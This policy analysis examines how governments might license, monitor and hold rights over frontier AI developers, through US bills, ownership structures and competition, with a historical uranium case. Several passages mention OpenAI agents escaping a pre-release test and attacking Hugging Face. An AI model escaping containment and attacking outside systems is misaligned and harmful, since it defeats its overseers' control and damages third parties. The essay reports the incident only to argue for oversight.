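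The AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission can regulate a model once Europeans can use it but cannot act on an accident during its development.

### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed three main ways to replace the improvised controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The emergency powers and penalties listed for the FRONTIER Act come from the version introduced in July.

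| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| When | At any time, including during development | Before release | Before the company uses the model itself or releases it, and in emergencies |
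| On what test | Imminent catastrophic risk | The regulator's requirements for approval | Government safety standards, or unacceptable danger |
| Remedy | A temporary order, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for breaking it | No release without approval | A blocked release, civil penalties, and liability for harm to outsiders |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

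Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Targeted News Service carries Schiff's press release announcing the bill.

The FRONTIER Act relies on continuous checks and an emergency brake. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version, which places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each must hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The organisation judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If it finds that a catastrophe may be imminent, it must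 tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

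Under these rules, Lutnick could not have relied on that ground in June without giving Anthropic reasons and a chance to contest them. But the ban covers only one ground, and a Secretary who preferred a private letter could again cite foreign military intelligence. Congress would therefore also need to say whether export law applies to remote use of a model.

The penalties may be too low to deter a successful developer. If Larkspur, the invented AI developer, earned $50 million a day from a model, it would still keep $40 million a day after paying a daily fine of $10 million for defying an order. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry Larkspur's managers more than the fine.

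The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the Act would set minimum requirements that states may add to. Under the Act, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to develop them, and could require people to keep meaningful control of AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that the emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures only after 18 months.

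Another proposal, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would license the companies themselves, which would have to renew a federal charter every ten years and get approval for high-risk systems (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would apparently not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of unreleased models.

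### The bills' prospects

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act had two lead sponsors from different parties, Obernolte and Trahan, when it was announced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, a Republican, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). He has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, which drops the July bill's plan to replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that Trahan had published a summary of the revision but not its text.

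Like Senator Sanders's bill, these bills will lapse in January if Congress has not passed them. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need the support of about 31 more representatives and 11 more senators. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

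President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation and described an agreement with AI companies on safety principles as "morally binding" (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). But a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Late answers and the burden of proof

A licensing law must specify what happens when the government is late or the evidence is unclear. Under a strict licence, the developer must wait for approval. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, and possibly 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory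 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, proposes a weaker version of release approval. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings and its response. It could also release the model if CAISI did not finish its evaluation in time. Publication would put some pressure on developers that care about their reputation, but one willing to accept bad publicity could release a model that CAISI considered dangerous.

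In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) notes that under a deadline like this, the evaluation is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. Suppose CAISI can test 20 models a year and developers submit 30. If a missed deadline permits release, ten models a year go out untested, or CAISI tests all 30 less thoroughly. If developers must wait for an answer, the queue grows by ten models a year and holds a year's work after two years. Congress can choose whether the shortage of evaluators harms the public or the developers, but ending the shortage requires more evaluators.

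Anthropic drafted a bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, after the company had circulated it in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one then before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the bill.

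A court hearing would protect a developer from a minister acting on a grudge, which Anthropic had reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. But the developer holds most of the evidence about a new model, and a judge would have to weigh it before the release. "Imminent" is also a difficult standard for this technology, because a model that helps people design a pathogen may cause no harm for a year, and by then anyone who has copied its weights can keep using it. The FRONTIER Act also uses "imminent" but lets the Secretary act first and justify the order afterwards, which is better suited to a danger that nobody can reverse.

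Anthropic's public proposals are stronger than the leaked text. In June it suggested a testing system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for a power to block unsafe models, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. He also suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

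### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators work at the developer, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. They could follow a model's training, learn which tests went badly and notice when managers leave a bad result out of the application to release it. An evaluator who first sees the model when the developer applies has little time to understand it.

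Evaluators could also watch what a developer does before any release. Woodward and Rogoyski criticise regulators for concentrating on the terms of public release when the Hugging Face attack came from poor containment during a test. A licence that covered only releases would not have applied to that test. An evaluator at OpenAI could have seen the warnings in late June and asked why the tests were continuing. The law would also have to let her call someone with the power to stop them.

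Private organisations could recruit examiners faster and pay them more than a government agency could, but a developer that chooses and pays its own examiner has an incentive to pick a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this by licensing the examiners. Gottheimer argues that private examiners also lack the security clearances to replace government reviews, which matters for tests that use secret information about weapons. Khan adds that with only about five leading laboratories, a government team might be quicker to set up than a new industry of private examiners.

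Government evaluators seem better suited to weapons-related tests and on-site access, while private ones can handle routine audits. But being on site is not enough. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident government inspectors, yet serious corrosion of its reactor vessel head went undetected for years. Evaluators should rotate between AI developers every year or two, hold no shares in any of them, and report to an agency that is not also responsible for promoting the industry.

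### Does approval help attackers and large companies?

Opponents of prior approval argue that defenders need the newest models as soon as possible. Models that can break into a network can also find its weak points for the owner to repair. Woodward and Rogoyski regard access to frontier AI as a growing part of national cyber defence, and the June shutdown cut off that access for hospitals and banks as well as spies.

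A staged release answers much of this objection. If selected defenders can use a model for 30 days while evaluators examine it, they can repair flaws before attackers get access. The partial exemption of 26 June worked this way for American infrastructure companies, but it did not help allied governments or organisations too small to get on the list. A head start is also useful only to those who can repair flaws quickly. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures, such as old software and default passwords, which defenders can fix without a frontier model.

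Attackers can also use other models. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights, on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. This suggests that delaying the release of a leading closed model does keep useful capabilities from attackers, but the benefit shrinks as open models improve. An approval period should therefore be short, and the regulator should end it early when models of similar ability are already freely available.

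The other common objection is that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and test laboratories. Khan compares the tests in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. The strength of this objection depends on where the law sets its thresholds and who pays. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verification only of companies that have already spent $10 billion, so it would be a minor expense for them and none for a start-up. The objection would be much stronger against a bill that required every developer to pay for approval.

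Private deals favour large companies too. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department for two and a half weeks, and OpenAI's chief executive could speak to the Secretary directly. A small developer that received the same letter might have run out of money before it got a meeting. Unpredictable orders also harm customers. MeriTalk reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August that its unpredictable approach might push companies and governments towards Chinese models. They asked for a public process based on a statute.

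Public rules would slow the government very little, and they would give developers written reasons and a hearing. Anthropic's models were offline soon after the company received a private letter, but a statute can also work quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model at once when the danger was too close to allow notice, and would then have 45 days to justify a longer order. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic, however, said on the day it received the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

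## How ownership limits government rights

A licence condition binds a developer regardless of who owns it, but the value of a block of shares, a board seat or a special share depends on the other owners. They may hold more votes, choose more directors or move the business somewhere the government's right does not apply.

### Anthropic's two single shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company makes before it sells shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Two of them consist of one share each and decide who controls the company:

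- The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- The Class F share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

Neither share entitles its holder to any of the profits. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes unless the law requires it. A Class N share becomes a Class A share when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. Employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class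 A holders generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

A majority of Anthropic's seven founders decides how to cast the Class F share's votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control the share alone. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. The seven would then together own about 4.5% of the Class A shares but still cast more than half the votes.

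It is unclear how secure the trust's power is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Three weeks earlier, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found nothing in the charter of the time that let other shareholders overrule it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the writer presumed that any such mechanism was in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. A government would want to read that agreement before counting on the trustees to restrain the company.

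The trustees' power to choose directors also gives them only limited control. They do not set strategy, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes. The four current trustees are the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If they appoint capable directors who know little about AI, managers will still decide what to release in practice.

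### What 5% would buy

Suppose a government bought 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so the government would have

0.05 × 49.9% ≈ 2.5%

of the total. If four founders agreed on how to cast the Class F share, they would win any vote that needs a simple majority, and the government would lose even if it owned every Class A share. The founders' own holdings confirm the arithmetic. Each has 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* converts to 1.6% of the total votes. Adding seven such holdings to the Class F share gives the founders about 61%.

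If the founders fail to reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so a government stake of 5% of Class A would count as a full 5% of the vote and might tip a close result. Seven founders voting yes or no can fail to reach a majority only if someone abstains or the decision needs more than a simple majority.

France could block a resolution at Renault with about a fifth of the shares because no other shareholder controlled the company. At Anthropic, a government could lose a shareholder vote even if every other investor sided with it. Anthropic has already put about 5% of its equity into its own Public Benefit Fund, the same percentage as the public stake that OpenAI proposed, but the fund's Class N shares carry no votes.

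A government veto over a specified decision applies however the shareholders vote. If the charter required the government's consent to a sale, the founders could not complete one without it, whether they held 61% of the votes or 100%.

A government would also need the founders' votes to get a veto. In Delaware, changing a charter normally takes a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of shareholder votes. Anthropic's board answers mostly to the trust, and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes, so a government would have to persuade the trust and the founders. Ordinary investors could neither grant the veto nor refuse it.

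Investors seem willing to accept weaker voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that investors would also accept a government veto, because a minister, unlike a founder, may not want the company to prosper, and perhaps only the most promising companies can persuade investors to give up their votes.

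The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The government's 5% of Class A would then carry 5% of the general vote. The trust would keep its right to choose most directors, and the board would split into three groups with three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers (Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

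Today a buyer cannot acquire Anthropic without the founders' consent, so a government might see little need for a veto over a sale. The veto would be more useful once the founders had gone and a buyer could acquire enough votes on the stock exchange, but by then the government would have to ask a much larger group of shareholders to grant it.

### OpenAI's foundation and its largest investor

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) says OpenAI changed the plan after she and California's attorney general intervened. As a result, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors.

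When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft 27%, a stake worth $135 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Foundation chooses the board, although Microsoft is the largest investor. New investment has probably reduced both percentages since, but the Foundation's right to appoint directors does not shrink with its shareholding. A government that bought more of OpenAI than the Foundation owns would still need the Foundation's agreement to get a director.

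Microsoft's experience shows that a blocking right can be traded for concessions. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft agreed to it in return for its stake and new partnership terms, which extend its access to OpenAI's models through 2032. According to Fortune (2025), the concessions it extracted were significant. Like the British government at Britoil, Microsoft gave up a veto in exchange for promises it could not have won by voting. But Microsoft was bargaining over a single event that OpenAI badly wanted, and a government with a veto over routine releases would rarely have as much leverage.

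### DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, and together they had just over half of the votes according to Alphabet's annual report for 2024. Alphabet can replace a subsidiary's directors, move its staff and decide which part of the group trains the next model.

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's power as owner when it bought the London company in January 2014, for a reported £400 million. They asked for an ethics board to oversee their technology and a promise that nobody would use it for military purposes. Google never published the names of the board's members.

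DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's managers had told staff in April. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory. In February 2025, Google also dropped its 2018 public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

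DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. It could hardly have sued its parent either, because a parent appoints the directors who decide whether a subsidiary sues. The founders might have sued over promises in the sale contract, but by then they worked for Google.

A government is better placed than DeepMind's founders were, because the parent company does not appoint or pay it. But it can waste this advantage by signing with a subsidiary instead of the parent. If Britain held a special share in DeepMind's British subsidiary, it might be able to stop that subsidiary from closing its London office. Unless Alphabet promised otherwise, Google could still give the next model to a team in California, leaving Britain with a veto over an office that had less and less work.

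In 2014, Britain had no general law for screening purchases of AI companies. Since January 2022, buyers of many British AI companies have had to notify the government, which can block a purchase or impose conditions. Those conditions could include a promise from the parent company.

### Control can pass without a sale

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, an American AI developer, and most of its roughly 70 employees. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models. Inflection kept its name, its shareholders and its own copy of the models, so a government veto over a sale of the company would not have applied. But Inflection no longer had the team that built its models, and turned to adapting AI for business customers.

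Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Inflection's team and its know-how together amounted to a business, and that Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to affect competition much.

Google's Windsurf deal was similar in that Google licensed the technology but took no shares. Three days later, another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf. A government veto over a sale of Windsurf would have applied only to Cognition's purchase, after the people Google wanted had left.

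A government veto can block a licence that would make a company's departing researchers much more valuable to their new employer, though it cannot stop them from leaving. The terms of a special share could therefore treat a licence as a change of control if the same buyer hires more than, say, a quarter of the research staff within a year. The buyer might respond by hiring the staff without the licence. The old company would then have a legal claim if the staff took its secrets with them, and its investors would have a strong reason to resist because they would receive no payment.

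Moving assets to a subsidiary is an older method. In December 2016 the American clothing retailer J.Crew transferred 72% of its trademark rights, worth $250 million by its own estimate, to a Cayman Islands subsidiary that its lenders could not reach. The lenders' long contract contained many restrictions, but J.Crew used the exceptions to make the transfer. If professional investors with a great deal of money at stake made this mistake, a ministry writing its first special share could easily make it too. A clause that extends the veto to every company in the group, like the one for Larkspur, closes the simplest version of this gap.

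A developer can also reincorporate abroad without moving its staff. The medical equipment maker Medtronic became an Irish company in 2015 by combining with a smaller competitor, but kept running its business from Minneapolis. Since 2022, a Delaware company has been able to convert into a foreign one with a majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. At a company like Anthropic, the board and four founders could be enough to approve the conversion.

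If a company re-registers abroad, foreign law determines what the special share means, and an American court may be unable to void a decision. Governments can prevent this more easily than a mass hiring, because re-registering requires a vote and public documents. U.S. Steel, for example, needs the U.S. government's consent to re-register abroad.

### Nexperia and its two governments

The Dutch government had no special share in Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, when it intervened in the company in autumn 2025. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that almost every car contains. Wingtech, a Chinese company with state-linked investors, has owned Nexperia since 2019.

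On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that no minister had used before. For a year he could block or reverse decisions that threatened Nexperia's future in Europe or the supply of its chips. The government said the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, was improperly moving production capacity, money and know-how out of Europe. Wingtech denied this and accused the Dutch of acting for political reasons. Court papers gave the accusation some support. They showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US export restrictions on Wingtech.

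Nexperia's European executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam. Within a week, the court suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an independent manager. These measures went further than a veto could and left Wingtech owning the company but unable to vote.

China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, most to a single plant in Dongguan, so the ban stopped much of the company's output from reaching its customers. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and at the end of October the Dutch head office stopped sending it silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut. Honda reduced production in North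 America, and European carmakers warned that their assembly lines might stop.

China began to grant exemptions in November, after a trade truce with the United States. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, which would have expired in September 2026, and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures did not depend on the order. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended in the meantime. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but did not run it, and the company's European and Chinese halves were in conflict.

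Supporters of the intervention can say that it achieved the minister's stated aim of keeping Nexperia's European factories and know-how from leaving. But China's export ban hurt the Dutch badly, and they gave up their order while China lifted only part of the ban. The minister's authority over the board in Nijmegen did not extend to the plant in Dongguan. The ban would have hurt the Dutch much less if they had required more packaging capacity outside China when Wingtech bought the company.

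If a European government took control of an American-owned AI laboratory, the parent company might still hold the only complete copy of the model weights and most of the computing power. The American government could also cut off foreign users, as it showed in June 2026 with its letter to Anthropic. The European government might then have the laboratory's researchers but no model for them to run. It could reduce this risk by requiring, before any dispute, that a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power be kept inside its borders, although the parent would be slow to agree.

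### Are a few owners easier to hold to account?

Concentrated ownership also helps the state. A regulator dealing with Anthropic knows which seven people can decide a shareholder vote and which trustees choose most of the board. It can meet them, ask them to sign commitments and hold them to those commitments. At a company with a million small shareholders, no small, identifiable group decides votes, and future managers may give little weight to promises made by the current ones.

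British bank regulation shows how personal responsibility can work. Since 2016 each senior manager of a bank has had to accept a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can fine managers who fail to meet them. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. They did not have to prove that the whole bank was at fault.

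Knowing who is responsible for a company's conduct is of limited use without legal power over that person. Everyone knew that Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta, and shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times reports that the company resisted until August 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Zuckerberg could ignore the activists because he held a majority of the votes. A government with 5% of the shares and no legal power over him would have been in the same position.

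Concentration also makes improper pressure easier. A president who wanted Anthropic's models to give friendlier answers about the government would have to win over only four founders, and could do so in private. The trust offers some protection, because its trustees hold no shares that the president could threaten and its directors could object. A licensing law could use the concentration more openly, by requiring the regulator's approval before anyone gained a say over a controlling share and by making the people who hold that say answer personally for any vote that causes the company to break its licence.

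## How competition limits government rights

A special share binds one developer, and a national licence binds the developers that operate in one country. Their competitors elsewhere can release what they like. Competition can therefore weaken a right that is sound on paper, in three ways:

- A delay costs the developer that obeys. Customers who want the newest model buy it from a competitor, so the developer has a reason to refuse the right at the start and to look for gaps in it later.
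- Developers outside the right carry on. If one of them releases an equally dangerous model, the government has delayed a company without protecting anyone.
- A state that needs the company hesitates to use its power. If a regulator shuts down the only supplier of something essential, the state suffers along with the company.

More competition makes delays costlier and less effective, but it also makes the state less hesitant, because the state can buy elsewhere.

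### A race between two developers

Suppose that Larkspur, the invented AI developer, has one competitor, Teasel, which is just as good. Whichever releases its next model first earns 100 from it, and the other earns 60. Each has an even chance of being first, so each expects

½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80

Now suppose the government has a veto over Larkspur's releases but not Teasel's, and holds Larkspur's model back until Teasel's is out. Larkspur earns 60, which is 20 less than it expected, and Teasel earns 100, which is 20 more. Teasel still releases its model, and no government evaluator has tested it.

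If the government delays both developers equally, each again has an even chance of being first and still expects 80. Applying the same delay to only one developer reduces what that developer expects by 20.

How much Larkspur minds the veto depends on how often the government uses it. If the government delays a fraction q of Larkspur's releases, Larkspur expects

(1 − q) × 80 + q × 60 = 80 − 20q

from each. A veto used on one release in twenty costs it an average of 1 per release, which it might accept in exchange for a government contract. A notice period that holds up every release long enough for Teasel to overtake costs the full 20 each time, even if the government never refuses anything.

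The example leaves out foreign competitors. Suppose there is a third developer abroad, equally good, and third place is worth 40. With no delay, each developer expects (100 + 60 + 40)/3, or about 67. If the government delays both Larkspur and Teasel, and the foreign developer goes first, the other two expect (60 + 40)/2 = 50. Even equal treatment at home then lowers what each of them expects by about 17, unless the foreign developer is too far behind to use the delay.

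It also leaves out buyers who value safety. A hospital or a bank may pay more for a model that independent evaluators have approved. If approval adds 20 to what Larkspur earns from second place, the delay costs it nothing. But developers spend the income from one model on computing for the next, so losing first place once may cost more than 20 in the long run.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

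Developers reason in much the same way in their safety policies, which set out when they will hold a model back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

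In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy largely dropped its earlier commitment to pause, whatever its competitors did, if it could not make a model safe enough. The new version separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly treats some safeguards as recommendations for every developer, because they would do little good if only one adopted them.

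Such clauses are reasonable, because strict safeguards on one model protect few people when a similar model without them is freely available. But the developer itself decides whether a competitor's model is dangerous enough to justify lowering its own safeguards, and it profits from lowering them. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the other developer still allows its safeguards to fall almost to that developer's level. California's law makes large developers follow the policies they publish, but does not forbid an exception of this kind. A licence condition that only enforced a developer's own policy would also allow the exception, so the regulator should have to approve any lowering of safeguards.

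### The United States Enrichment Corporation

The clearest older case of a company whose commercial interests conflicted with its duty to the state involves uranium. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Russia would dilute it into fuel for power stations, so that nobody could steal it or use it in a bomb again. Russia expected to earn about $12 billion, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

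The American buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which began work in 1993 as a government company. It ran the country's two enrichment plants, so each delivery from Russia replaced fuel it could have made itself. The industry prices enrichment in separative work units, which measure the effort needed to concentrate the useful form of uranium. Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, calculated that USEC could produce a unit for about $60, because of hidden subsidies, but had to pay Russia about $82. It therefore lost roughly $22 of profit on every unit it bought rather than made, or about $120 million a year at the planned 5.5 million units.

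Falkenrath was also concerned that Russia's atomic energy ministry competed with USEC for customers and that USEC already had more plant capacity than it could use. He did not blame USEC for behaving as any business would, but warned that it would be harder to direct as a private company than as a state-owned one. The government still sold USEC in July 1998 and received about $1.9 billion.

State ownership had not removed the conflict either. Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* reports that in 1996 Russia offered fuel from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium, but USEC, still a government company, refused to take more than 12 tonnes' worth because larger deliveries would leave its own plants underused.

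#### The terms meant to protect the programme

Officials saw the danger before the sale and tried to deal with it in advance. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, an account by a senior State Department adviser, and GAO describe the main terms:

- Price. At the government's direction, USEC agreed prices and quantities with Russia for 1997 to 2001. The price rose with American inflation, from $82.10 a unit in the first contract to about $90 in 2001.
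- Information. USEC had to report to the government every year, warn it of problems and consult the State Department before reviewing the contract with Russia.
- Replacement. The government could appoint another buyer alongside USEC or in its place. USEC could resign at 30 days' notice, but had to go on buying until the end of the following year.
- Plants. USEC could not close either enrichment plant before 2005 unless a "significant event" occurred, such as a fall in its credit rating below investment grade.

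#### The disputes

The sale caused the first crisis. Russia received prompt payment for enrichment but had trouble selling the natural uranium that made up the remaining third of the fuel's value. Three Western companies agreed in June 1998 to buy most of it. Then the industry learned that the Energy Department had given USEC a large stock of natural uranium, which USEC planned to sell. The Western companies expected prices to fall and withdrew within a month. Russia interrupted its deliveries, and Congress provided $325 million to buy the unsold uranium.

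In 1999 European competitors cut their prices, and the market price of enrichment fell below what USEC was paying Russia. USEC asked the government for $200 million over two years and threatened to resign as its agent. Neff argues that the company was still making about $30 on each Russian unit, because it was reselling under older contracts with higher prices. That would come to about $134 million on the 4.5 million units delivered that year. The energy secretary told USEC that its real need might be "much lower, or zero".

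The government had the right to replace USEC but no plan for doing so. A 1998 presidential order required a committee of officials to prepare one, but GAO found that the committee had not. Officials nevertheless began interviewing other companies, and in December 1999 USEC dropped its demand. The company said giving up the role would cost more in the long run than keeping it.

The promise to keep both plants open lasted less than two years. Two agencies cut USEC's credit rating in February 2000, which triggered the exception, and in June the company announced that it would stop enrichment at its Ohio plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strongest sanction was to withdraw the certificate USEC needed, which it could do if the company's operation harmed the country's supply of enrichment. The commission's chairman wrote that withdrawal would itself harm that supply, so the commission took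 no action.

USEC also wanted a cheaper deal with Russia after 2001. Neff calculated that USEC's proposed formula would have let it buy a unit for about $73 in spring 2001 and resell it for $105. USEC was asking for import duties on its European competitors at the same time. Neff wrote that with a single agent, "the United States must serve that agent's interest, rather than the reverse", and he wanted the government to appoint a second buyer. He had proposed the programme in 1991, so he knew it well and had reason to be protective of it.

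USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, defended the company's record by saying that its purchases kept the programme going "at no cost to the U.S. government" (USEC, 2001). He left out the $325 million that Congress had spent partly because of USEC's uranium sales.

The government bargained better in 2002, when it withheld approval of a new price formula until USEC promised to build a modern enrichment plant by 2011 and to keep producing in Kentucky until then. The two sides announced that agreement on 18 June, and the government approved the formula the next day. The new contract also provided for any adjustments needed for Russia to receive at least $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013.

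#### Bankruptcy and success

The last shipment left the port of Baltimore for Kentucky on 10 December 2013. By then Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes, the equivalent of 20,000 warheads, according to USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013). On 5 March 2014, USEC Inc. filed for bankruptcy. The filing covered only the parent company, and daily operations continued, according to a USEC presentation from that spring. The company emerged later that year as Centrus Energy, without a working enrichment plant of its own, as World Nuclear News' *Centrus files first results* reported. The modern plant it had promised in 2002 never operated commercially.

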